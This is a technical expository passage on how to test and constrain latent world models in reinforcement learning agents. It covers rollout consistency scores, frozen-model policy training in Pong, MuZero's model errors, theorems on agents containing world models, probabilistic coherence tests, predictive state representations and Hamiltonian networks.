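The LRC score is undefined for a constant encoder because both sums in the formula are zero. But a partly collapsed encoder can score 100%. If it stores only the shade of the background, which differs between episodes but not within them, the latent dynamics can predict that shade perfectly even though the latent state contains nothing about the cart. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also fit probes for the physical state. Accurate probes are evidence for the second condition but don't prove it, because two physical states that are rare in the test data could still share a latent state.

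LRC also depends on the relative scaling of the encoder's coordinates. Suppose the cart's encoder stores position and velocity, and the latent dynamics wrongly predict an unchanged position and zero velocity. After 30 steps, LRC is 42%. If the encoder multiplies position by 10 and the physical errors stay the same, LRC rises to 73%. Small differences in LRC between models with different encoders therefore mean little.

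Randomness in the environment causes a different problem. In the tiger problem, the best single forecast of the belief after one more sound is the current belief. If every test episode starts from a belief of 0.85, a model with the right probabilities predicts 0.85 every time and gets an LRC of zero. The study avoids this by using deterministic environments. DreamerV3's latent dynamics are still random in these environments, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider averaged 500 sampled rollouts for each episode.

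They also tested how LRC relates to reward when no learning is involved. A planner balanced the pole in CartPole using the true simulator as its model, and they added noise to different parts of that model. Noise in the transitions lowered both LRC and reward, while probes still recovered the state perfectly because the encoding had not changed. With noise in the encoder and exact transitions, LRC could collapse while reward stayed high. Small errors in the starting state grow over a long rollout, but a planner that gets a new observation after each action may never need the later steps.

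### Three models on three tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated control tasks. In Pendulum and CartPole, the agent swings a pole upright and balances it, and in Reacher it moves the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. They trained each model four times on images and four times on the true state, which includes velocities. They then measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, using random actions designed to cover a wide range of motion.

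The table gives their CartPole results, including an experiment in which they supplied the true velocities along with the images. Velocity error is a nonlinear probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
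| DreamerV3 | Images and velocity | 37.9% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | Three images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | Three images and velocity | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | One image | 27.7% | 130.6% |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and velocity | 79.5% | 1.8% |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWorldModel | Three images | 96.7% | 10.2% |
| LeWorldModel | Three images and velocity | 99.6% | 1.3% |
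| LeWorldModel | One image | 79.4% | 130.4% |
| LeWorldModel | One image and velocity | 99.3% | 1.3% |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high reward from images despite their inaccurate rollouts. Both have networks trained on reward, which can make up for poor latent dynamics. LeWorldModel has no such networks and depends on its rollouts to plan. On CartPole, it earned a reward of 757 with the true state but 151 with three images, despite an LRC of 96.7% at ten steps. Ten steps last only 0.2 seconds, much less than the time needed to swing a pole upright.

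When trained on the true state, LeWorldModel still had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider count it as having solved CartPole. The abstract's claim that none of the models solves the task by faithfully modelling the environment is therefore too strong for models trained on the true state.

The training data also make it hard to compare the three models. LeWorldModel trained on 1,000 episodes from the same kind of random policy that produced the test episodes, plus 1,000 from a trained TD-MPC2 agent. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own experience, so the random motion in the test was probably less familiar to them. Comparing the image and true-state versions of the same model is safer. With true states, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 both scored above 95% after ten steps of the same random motion, so unfamiliar motion alone can't explain their low scores with images.

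### Velocity and nonlinear inputs

Across the three tasks, the probes' errors were mostly 0 to 7% of the control's for position and 3 to 22% for velocity. The models trained on images did much worse on velocity than those trained on true states. Prediction errors were largest where the cart or pole moved fastest.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested whether missing velocity was the cause. During training, they gave the encoder the true velocities of the cart and pole along with each image. In the rollout test, they supplied velocity only for the starting latent state, so the latent dynamics had to update it from then on. Adding velocity raised TD-MPC2's LRC at ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8% and also helped LeWorldModel. They write that it had no effect on DreamerV3, but in their table DreamerV3's LRC falls from 63.8% to 37.9%. This may be because velocity reached the posterior but not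 the prior, and the prior makes the forecasts in a rollout.

Better rollouts did not reliably bring more reward. LeWorldModel's reward rose only from 151 to 178 with three images, TD-MPC2's changed little, and DreamerV3's fell. Even the longest horizon in this test, 30 steps, covers just 0.6 seconds. (The paper says 0.3 seconds in one place, but its time step is 0.02 seconds.)

The remaining gap might arise because the images are a complicated nonlinear function of the state. To distinguish this from the effect of missing information, the researchers replaced the images with scrambled versions of CartPole's five state variables. They passed the variables through one, two or three fixed matrices, with a simple nonlinear function between successive matrices. Every step is invertible, so the scrambled numbers contain the same information as the originals.

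LeWorldModel solved the task with no matrices or one, and failed with two or three. A single matrix has no nonlinear function after it, so it produces a linear mixture, like the encoder that stored x + v and x − v. The failures began when the first nonlinearity was added. The probe's error for position was about 0.5% with one matrix and more than 1.5% with two. LeWorldModel's error from images was slightly above 1%, and it failed there too.

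All of these results come from small, deterministic environments. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider offer them as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, and do not claim that every latent world model fails in these ways.

### Training a new policy inside a frozen model

LRC compares vectors, and some errors in a vector may not matter. A more practical test is to freeze the world model, train a new policy inside it from scratch, and then run that policy in the real environment. Lu, Xia and colleagues (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026) did this with five agents that learn from images. They first trained each agent's policy and world model together, as usual, then kept only the model. They trained the new policy by the same method as the original, but without any experience from the real game.

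A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the return lies between −21 and 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each number is an average over 20 real games, but Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Still, the drops are large and appear in models with very different designs. DIAMOND predicts images directly, Simulus predicts sequences of discrete codes, and the other three predict latent states.

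The researchers repeated the test on the 26 games of Atari100K, a benchmark that limits the agent to 100,000 steps of real experience. They left out DIAMOND because it would have needed more than two weeks per game. The new policy did worse than the original in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. The drop varied a lot between games. TWISTER's score fell from 97.8 to −0.7 in Boxing, but only from 87,665 to 81,410 in Crazy Climber. For Simulus, the new policy scored almost as well as the original in Freeway and better in three games. Some frozen models are therefore good enough to learn from, at least for the game they were trained on.

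Lu and colleagues ran each Pong model under a policy that someone else had trained in the real game to see what was wrong with the model. In these rollouts, the ball or paddle disappeared, the ball reversed direction for no reason, or the paddle failed to respond to the controls. Rollouts under the agents' original policies had looked right, so an auditor who watches only those could miss such errors.

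### How a policy exploits errors in its model

Training a policy inside a model can make the model's errors worse than they would be on random data, because training selects the actions that the model scores highest. Suppose a planner compares plans that are all worth 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.5 among 10 plans, 2.5 among 100, and 3.2 among 1,000, so searching more plans raises the chosen plan's estimated value without raising its true value.

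Suppose the model makes the ball in Pong disappear whenever it reaches a lower corner, so that neither side scores. A policy that plays properly wins 40% of rallies and loses 60%, for an average reward of −0.2 per rally. A policy that lets every ball go into the corner gets 0 in the model, so training favours it. In the real game, the ball goes past the paddle every time and the policy loses 21–0.

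Ordinary training tends to correct this. The agent tries the trick in the real game and loses points, the replay buffer records what happened, and the model learns that the ball doesn't disappear. A frozen model can't learn this, so nothing in training discourages the trick.

Lu and colleagues suggest a related explanation for their results. During ordinary training, the model may only need to be accurate for behavior close to the current policy, because new data keep correcting it as the policy changes. They tested this by stopping updates to the model partway through training while the agent continued to play and learn. All runs lasted one and a half times as long as normal training.

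| When the model was frozen | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| At 50% of normal training | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| At 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At 100% | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

The DreamerV3 results fit the explanation well. Its policy scored −5.5 after normal training in the main experiment, and further training with a fixed model left it at −21.0. DIAMOND and TWISTER also got worse, but Simulus didn't, and STORM got worse only when the model was frozen early. STORM's result is especially hard to reconcile with the explanation, because a new policy trained in its final model scored −21.0, while the existing policy kept its score of about 20 with the model frozen at the same point. Perhaps the model was good enough to maintain a skilled policy but not to train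 a new one, whose mistakes lead to situations that were rare in the model's training data.

These scores don't prove that the policies exploited errors in the model, because Lu and colleagues report only each policy's return in the real game, not its return inside the model. A policy that scores −21 in the real game has exploited the model if it scores 15 inside it, but has failed to learn if it scores −21 there too. STORM's new policies scored exactly zero in 13 of the 26 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns about 10,780. That looks more like a failure to learn, which would fit a model in which actions often had no effect.

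### MuZero by its own standard

LRC would be an unfair test of MuZero, which has no training target for the next latent state. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, instead tested it on what it was trained to predict. They started from a real state, chose a sequence of h actions, and compared the discounted reward that the model predicted with the reward the environment gave:

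error = | Σₖ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ γᵏr̂ₜ₊ₖ |, with k running from 0 to h − 1

The experiments used 30 MuZero agents trained on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For MuZero's own behaviour, the errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with the horizon h, even though h never exceeded the number of steps the model had rolled forward in training.

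He et al. then evaluated every possible eight-step action sequence in Cart Pole and every four-step sequence in the other two environments. The error tended to be larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also gave inaccurate values for the policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, since the search will avoid a good policy if the model gives it a low value.

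MuZero's tree search uses a policy network to decide which actions to try. At each point in the search, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(z, a) + c · π(a | z) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where π is the policy network's probability for the action, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total for all actions, and c is about 1.25. After 25 tries, an untried action with π = 0.5 has a bonus of about 3.1, while one with π = 0.01 has a bonus of about 0.06. The search will rarely get round to the second action unless the others look bad.

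To find out how much the search depends on this guidance, He and colleagues gave every action the same π and replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts, so that the result depended mainly on the model. This unguided search worked with the true simulator, but with MuZero's model it worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Guided search did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

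Experiments in Cart Pole confirmed that guided searches visited action sequences on which the model's errors were smaller. The policy network therefore saves computation and keeps the search in the region where the model is reliable, which limits how far the search can exploit errors. MuZero can play very well with such a model, but people shouldn't rely on the model to predict what would happen after an unusual action.

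### The argument that capable agents must contain a world model

These failures seem to conflict with a theorem in Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. It concerns agents that accept a goal as an input and choose actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ sets its minimum competence, in that its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible for every goal of that length. The theorem states that the agent's choices then determine every transition probability P of the environment, with an error of at most

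√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that can't both be met, and we infer from its first action which one is more likely to succeed. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with unknown probability. We could ask the agent to press it 100 times and aim for the door to open either at most k times or more than k times, with a different first action for each goal. A competent agent will pick "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches at about k = 30, we can tell that the probability must be close to 0.3 without looking inside the agent or pressing the button.

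For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.25 for goals with 10 subgoals, 0.075 for 100 and 0.024 for 1,000. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. With P = 0.01 and 100 subgoals, the bound is 0.015, larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not know that the event can happen. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can't learn anything useful about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is only good at goals it can reach in one step.

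The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes the full state, and that every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proposes extending it to agents that observe only part of the state.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover a model from an agent's Q-values instead of its choices. For each goal g, the Q-value of an action is an average over the states it might lead to:

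Q(s, a, g) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · M(s′, g)

M(s′, g) is the reward for arriving in s′ plus the discounted value of continuing from there. The agent's Q-values and policy, together with the known rewards, determine M, so the only unknown is P.

One goal is usually not enough when chance is involved. Suppose an action can lead to a left, middle or right room, and for the first goal M is 1, 0.5 and 0 in these rooms. A Q-value of 0.5 could mean that the action always leads to the middle room, or that it leads left or right with equal probability. For a second goal, let M be 0, 1 and 0. If the Q-value for that goal is 0, the action never leads to the middle room, so the probabilities must be 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Letcher and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment with chance, having as many goals as states is enough for almost any choice of rewards. Without chance, a single goal is enough for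 almost any reward function.

For larger problems they introduce P-learning, which keeps the agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until the equation above holds as nearly as possible. They applied it to an agent trained on Reacher with only four goals, each a position for the fingertip. The Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012. In much the same test that the Pong models failed, new policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were nearly optimal for three unseen goals, one of which was to reach a given velocity.

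The models extracted from more successful Reacher agents were more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. In a second environment, MountainCar, Letcher and colleagues extracted models from one agent trained to reach positions and another trained to reach velocities. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as evidence that agents with different objectives can contain nearly the same world model. But the extraction method, which was the same for both agents, might also have caused the errors the models share.

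### What would reconcile the results

The theorems concern a different kind of agent from the ones that failed the tests. Richens and colleagues assume an agent that is competent at many long goals, and Letcher and colleagues in most cases need Q-values for several goals. The agents that failed had mostly learned one task each. An agent that only plays Pong to win doesn't need to know what happens when it deliberately misses the ball, and neither theorem implies that it knows this.

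LRC and frozen-model training test the latent dynamics, the component built to make predictions. The theorems instead concern information that someone can recover from the policy or the Q-values, whether or not the agent has latent dynamics. An agent could therefore meet the theorems' conditions and still have poor rollouts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 might contain predictive information that makes up for errors in the latent dynamics.

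The inputs also differ. Letcher and colleagues' Reacher agent received joint angles and velocities, and they state that their work does not cover partial observability. The image-based models in the LRC study had trouble with velocity, and models trained on true states made much better predictions. Accurate extraction from an agent that receives velocity is therefore little evidence that extraction would be accurate for an agent that has to infer velocity from images.

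One experiment could address all three differences. A researcher would train the same kind of agent from images on one goal, then on ten, then on a hundred, and measure how often each agent fails as goals get longer. For each agent, they would also compute LRC, train a new policy inside the frozen latent dynamics, and extract a second model from the Q-values. They would run all these tests on both the agent's own behaviour and unfamiliar actions. If the latent dynamics improve as goals are added, narrow training probably caused the earlier failures. If only the extracted model improves, the agent's knowledge of the environment is in its Q-values, and examining its rollouts would miss it. If the agent becomes competent at long and varied goals while both models stay inaccurate, the theorems' guarantees may not apply to agents that see only images.

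## Testing whether the latent state's predictions agree with one another

A rollout test compares a model with its environment, so it needs real observations. A probabilistic coherence test checks only whether the model's own predictions are consistent with one another under the rules of probability, so an auditor can run it without a simulator or labels for the true state. If the predictions conflict, at least one is wrong, but consistent predictions can still all be wrong.

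### Sums and chained forecasts

The simplest check is whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Most neural networks pass it automatically, because their last step turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers and divides each by the total. This doesn't guarantee that separate outputs agree with one another.

A second check compares forecasts over different horizons. Suppose the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 before each sound, and the agent assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left. One step later, that probability is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78. Two steps later, it is 0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.1 = 0.724. If a network has a separate output for two steps ahead, that output must also be 0.724. This requirement is called the Chapman–Kolmogorov condition.

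*MDN-VJEPA* (2026) describes a latent world model with a loss term that penalises the gap between a direct forecast and one made by chaining one-step forecasts. If the one-step forecasts are exactly right, the chained forecast is right too, and the term pulls the direct forecast toward the truth. If the one-step forecasts are wrong, the direct and chained forecasts can agree but share the same error.

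Chaining one-step predictions works when the model predicts full distributions, but often fails when it predicts only averages. Suppose a variable's next value is the square of its current value, plus or minus 1 with equal probability. From 0, the next value is 1 or −1, so its average is 0. The value after that is 0 or 2, so its average is 1, but a model that feeds its average of 0 back into itself predicts 0 again. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) notes that chained averages are correct for linear systems with Gaussian noise and full observations, but not in general. TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel predict a single next vector, so they have this problem wherever chance matters.

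### The averaging test

The third test checks whether the current belief equals the average of the possible next beliefs, weighting each by the probability of the observation that leads to it. An agent that expects its belief to rise after the next observation should raise it now.

Take the original tiger problem, where the tiger stays put, and a belief in "left" of 0.85. The next sound comes from the left with probability 0.745 and takes the belief to 0.9698. Otherwise the belief falls to 0.5. The average is

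0.745 × 0.9698 + 0.255 × 0.5 = 0.85

If a learned readout gives 0.99 and 0.60 instead, the average is about 0.89, so the readout is incoherent. The auditor can show this without knowing where the tiger is.

If the quantity changes over time, the average has to match the forecast for the next step, not the current belief. In the switching tiger example above, the correct average is 0.78, so an auditor who expected it to equal the current belief, 0.85, would fail a perfect agent.

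The averaging test can also detect forgetting. Suppose an agent remembers only the last sound, and its readout is 0.85 after a sound from the left and 0.15 after one from the right. Both readouts match how often the tiger is on the left. But when the readout is 0.85, the average next readout is 0.745 × 0.85 + 0.255 × 0.15 ≈ 0.67, not 0.85, because the agent will discard the sound it has just used. An agent that always reports 0.5 passes the test even though it has learned nothing.

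### Turning the test into a score

Statisticians call the averaging property the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests it in language models by fitting a line that predicts the change in a belief from the belief before it, using many such pairs. If the property holds, the slope is zero. The method averages over real observations, so it does not need the model's own probabilities for the next observation.

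This convenience also makes the test sensitive to errors about the world. The earlier tiger agent, which took 85% reliable sounds to be 65% reliable, is coherent by its own probabilities. After one sound from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.65. A second sound from the left raises the belief to 0.775, and a sound from the right lowers it to 0.5. Because the second sound comes from the left more often than the agent expects, its belief averages 0.705 after that sound. By symmetry, a belief of 0.35 falls to 0.295 on average, so the slope of the change in belief against the current belief is about 0.37. *Martingale Score* interprets such violations as belief entrenchment, but this agent violates the test only because it trusts new evidence too little.

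Errors in the readout can also produce a slope. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a probe adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, a coherent agent gets a slope of −0.2, because readings that are too high tend to be followed by lower ones. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reduces this problem by using the belief from one step earlier as an instrument, a substitute whose error is unrelated to the current one.

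The same paper compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty, measured by b(1 − b), falls. For a coherent agent, the expected squared change in belief equals the expected fall in b(1 − b). In the tiger problem, both are 0.042 when the belief starts at 0.85. For the readout that gives 0.99 and 0.60, the squared change is 0.031 and the fall is 0.059, so the agent becomes certain faster than its evidence justifies.

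### States made of predictions

Some models use predictions as their state. In a predictive state representation (PSR), the state is a list of probabilities for tests. A test is a sequence of future actions and observations, and it succeeds if the agent takes those actions and receives those observations. *Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States* (Hamilton, Fard and Pineau, 2013) explains the theory using a table of these probabilities, with a row for each test and a column for each history. If the table has rank k, the probabilities of k suitable tests determine those of all the others through fixed linear formulas. Observable operator models are the version of PSRs without actions.

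In the tiger problem, while the agent keeps listening, two tests are enough: the next sound comes from the left, or it comes from the right. Call their probabilities p_L and p_R. At a belief of 0.85, the state is (0.745, 0.255). The probabilities of longer sequences follow from it:

P(left, then left) = 0.8725 p_L − 0.1275 p_R

P(left, then right) = 0.1275 p_L + 0.1275 p_R

These give 0.6175 and 0.1275. After a sound from the left, the agent divides both by 0.745 to get its new state, (0.829, 0.171), which corresponds to a belief of 0.97. The two formulas for a sound from the right are mirror images of these.

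A PSR can be smaller than the equivalent POMDP, and it never needs more core tests than the POMDP has states. The designer can learn the formulas by regression on counts of what followed each history, without choosing a set of hidden states in advance. This avoids the poor local solutions where methods that fit hidden states can get stuck. But Wiewiora's dissertation, *Modeling probability distributions with predictive state representations*, found that comparisons with other learning methods did not always favour PSRs.

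The idea still informs work on world models. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) show that the standard predictive model of an environment is a predictive state representation (PSR). They add that the model's structure can change if it has to predict only the futures that the agent's own behaviour produces.

### How a learned model produces negative probabilities

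The weight of −0.1275 above is not a mistake. In the correct model, p_L stays between 0.15 and 0.85, where the formula never gives a negative result.

Suppose, however, that limited data lead us to estimate the size of the weight on p_R as 0.17 instead of 0.1275 in both formulas, with the mirror-image error for sounds from the right. The probabilities of the next two sounds still add up to 1 after every history. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), every sequence of up to five sounds also has a non-negative probability. But three sounds from the right followed by three from the left get a probability of −0.006 instead of the correct 0.002. Just before the last of those sounds, the model gives "left" a probability of about −3 and "right" about 4.

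A search through ever longer sequences will eventually find a negative probability if there is one, but if it has found none so far, a longer sequence might still have one. Denis and Esposito prove in *Rational stochastic languages* that no algorithm can determine, for every multiplicity automaton, whether any sequence has a negative probability. A multiplicity automaton is a model that assigns a number to each finite string using weights that may be negative.

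Their proof starts from an earlier result about machines that accept each string w with some probability r(w). Given a threshold λ, no algorithm can always decide whether some string has r(w) below λ. Denis and Esposito build an automaton that assigns to each string

(r(w) − λ) / (k + 1)^(|w| + 1)

where k is the number of letters and |w| the length of the string. The denominator keeps the sum over all strings finite. If the sum is positive, they divide by it, so the new total is 1. The result is a probability distribution exactly when no string falls below the threshold, so an algorithm that could check validity would also answer the undecidable question. Checking the sum is easy by comparison, and takes only polynomial time. For observable operator models, *Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* credits the undecidability result to Wiewiora.

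Some models can be proved valid even though the general problem is undecidable. The correct tiger model, for example, is valid because its starting state lies in the range from 0.15 to 0.85, every update stays in that range, and every state in the range gives non-negative probabilities. The general argument uses a cone instead of a range, where a cone is a set that contains every positive multiple of its members. Finding a suitable cone for a learned model is difficult.

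### Repairs and their costs

A crude repair sets negative probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. In the example, the model would then assign zero probability to a sound from the left, when its real probability is 0.255. If that sound occurred, the update would divide by zero.

Another repair allows only non-negative weights, which turns the model into a hidden Markov model. That guarantees valid probabilities but can make the model much larger. *Learning rational stochastic languages* reports that for any N, some distribution can be described by three states with signed weights but needs N states with non-negative ones. Some distributions have no finite model with non-negative weights. One is the "probability clock", whose predictions keep oscillating during a run of identical observations.

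Norm-observable operator models instead compute each probability as the squared length of a vector, which can't be negative. They can represent a probability clock, but in 2019 researchers did not know whether they could represent every hidden Markov model. Hidden quantum Markov models can, because their state is a matrix with non-negative eigenvalues. However, they may need n² dimensions to match a hidden Markov model with n states.

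Denis and Esposito also prove that if a computer can list a family of automata with rational weights, and every member is valid, the family must leave out some distribution that another such automaton can represent.

A neural network that predicts one observation at a time avoids negative probabilities more easily, because multiplying its next-observation probabilities along a sequence always gives a valid distribution. Its predictions can conflict only where a separate output or a probe gives a second estimate of the same quantity.

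### Same state, same future

A model can define a valid distribution and still make different predictions after equivalent histories. In the tiger problem, hearing the tiger on the left and then on the right should lead to the same predictions as hearing it in the opposite order. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, developed two tests of this kind of consistency for deterministic environments with finitely many states. Unlike the checks above, these tests require knowing which histories lead to the same state.

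The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and looks for a continuation that the model accepts after one and rejects after the other. A pair scores 1 if the test finds no such continuation and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, the model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 0.01. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of true differences between their continuations that the model captures, and its precision is the share of the model's differences that are true.

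Checking only next-step predictions can miss serious failures. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, using shortest paths, shortest paths on a map with altered distances, or random walks.

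| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model found the true shortest path 97% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93% of the time when they replaced half its turns. However, the street map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the random-walk model's routes contained impossible streets, and they concluded that the model was far from having recovered the real map.

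Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Editing the encoded position made the model choose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of test scenes, compared with 8% for edits toward random intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. Both histories decoded to the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. The failures came later, during the continuation. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, and when its signal for the current position weakens, another intersection can become more active and produce an illegal turn. This happened mostly on long rides still far from their destination, which were rare in training.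 When they kept the histories the same but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

A failed compression test therefore shows that the predictions conflict, but not that the latent states differed when the two histories ended. Strengthening the correct position signal raised the score only from 0.524 to 0.691, so many failures remained. The more favourable reading also applies only to the random-walk model. In the shortest-path model that Beckmann and colleagues examined, only 12.7% of intersections reached the same decoding accuracy.

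Next-step prediction alone does not force a transformer to compress its history, because it can look up old inputs whenever it needs them. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) also train the transformer to predict its next latent state from its current one and the next input. They prove that if both the next-step and next-latent predictions are exact, the latent state contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two smaller random-walk models, this extra training raised the accuracy of a probe for street connections from 81.9% to 94.8%, but raised compression only from 0.523 to 0.556.

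### Few tests on reinforcement learning agents

Recent coherence tests mostly concern language models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) comes closer to testing an agent's latent state, because it uses a probe to read beliefs from inside a language model during games. It correlates each change in the log odds with the change that Bayes' rule requires. But correlation ignores scale. In the tiger problem, each sound should move the log odds by 1.73, and an agent that always moved them by half as much would still get a perfect correlation.

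*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train language-model agents to act on their stated beliefs, which is a different property from making predictions that agree with one another. Acting on a belief doesn't help if the belief is overconfident. When the untrained agent's stated belief named a single answer before the evidence justified it, the agent committed to that answer on 71.6 to 99.4% of turns, depending on the task.

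Few published studies test whether the predictions of recurrent or latent-variable reinforcement learning agents are probabilistically coherent. Kuo and colleagues compared latent states with exact beliefs, and latent rollout consistency compares latent states with the environment, so neither method checks whether an agent's predictions agree with one another.

DreamerV3 would be a natural place to start, because it has both a prior and a posterior for the random part of its latent state. If the model is coherent, the average posterior over the images it predicts equals the prior. An auditor could decode many images from samples of the prior, add the pixel noise that the model assumes, encode the results, and compare the average posterior with the prior. The test might well fail, because DreamerV3's loss allows a 1-nat gap between posterior and prior.

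### When incoherence costs reward

The readout that gives 0.99 and 0.60 doesn't necessarily reduce the tiger agent's reward. If the agent opens a door only when its belief in one side exceeds 0.95, it acts as it would with the correct values of 0.97 and 0.5. Incoherence also doesn't reduce reward if it affects only outputs that the policy and planner don't use, or if it comes from the auditor's probe.

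It can cost reward when a planner compares values across time. At a belief of 0.85, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −6.5. Listening first and then opening that door whatever the sound is worth −7.5, since the sound costs 1 and changes nothing. With next beliefs of 0.99 and 0.60, the planner calculates

0.745 × 8.9 + 0.255 × (−34) − 1 ≈ −3.0

If the planner had only these two plans, it would give up reward to hear a sound that it would then ignore. A planner that can also listen again has better options, but it still overestimates the value of a sound and may listen too often.

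## Adding physical or structural constraints

Coherence and rollout tests can reveal a faulty latent state, but they don't repair it, and retraining may remove one error while introducing another. A designer can also rule out some errors in advance by restricting the latent dynamics, fixing the form of the latent state, or adding training targets. Each constraint relies on an assumption about the environment, and if that assumption is false, the agent may do worse than it would with no constraint.

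### Deriving motion from an energy function

Hamiltonian mechanics describes a physical system by its position q, its momentum p (mass times velocity in the simplest case) and a function H(q, p), which is usually the total energy. Hamilton's equations give the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, H is p²/2m + kq²/2. The first equation gives dq/dt = p/m, the velocity, and the second gives dp/dt = −kq, the spring's force.

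A Hamiltonian neural network learns a function Ĥ in place of H and computes the motion from its slopes. The learned energy then stays constant along every trajectory:

dĤ/dt = (∂Ĥ/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂Ĥ/∂p)(dp/dt)

= (∂Ĥ/∂q)(∂Ĥ/∂p) − (∂Ĥ/∂p)(∂Ĥ/∂q) = 0

This is true even of an untrained network. A Lagrangian neural network derives acceleration from kinetic energy minus potential energy, written as a function of position and velocity. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, treat Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks as sharing the same structure and built-in assumptions.

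The proof applies to the learned energy Ĥ, not the true energy H. Training fits only the slopes of Ĥ, because only the slopes affect the motion. Gruver and colleagues point out that small errors in slope can add up to a large error in energy. In their tests on simulated pendulums, the true energy drifted steadily during rollouts from Hamiltonian networks, about as much as it did with ordinary networks that had the same prediction error.

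Hamiltonian motion also preserves area. A patch of starting states on a graph of momentum against position may move and stretch over time, but its area stays the same. *HaM-World* (2026), which introduces a latent world model for planning, gives this as a reason to use Hamiltonian structure. An unconstrained model that shrinks the differences between states by 5% per step leaves only 36% of them after 20 steps, which makes the planner's options harder to distinguish.

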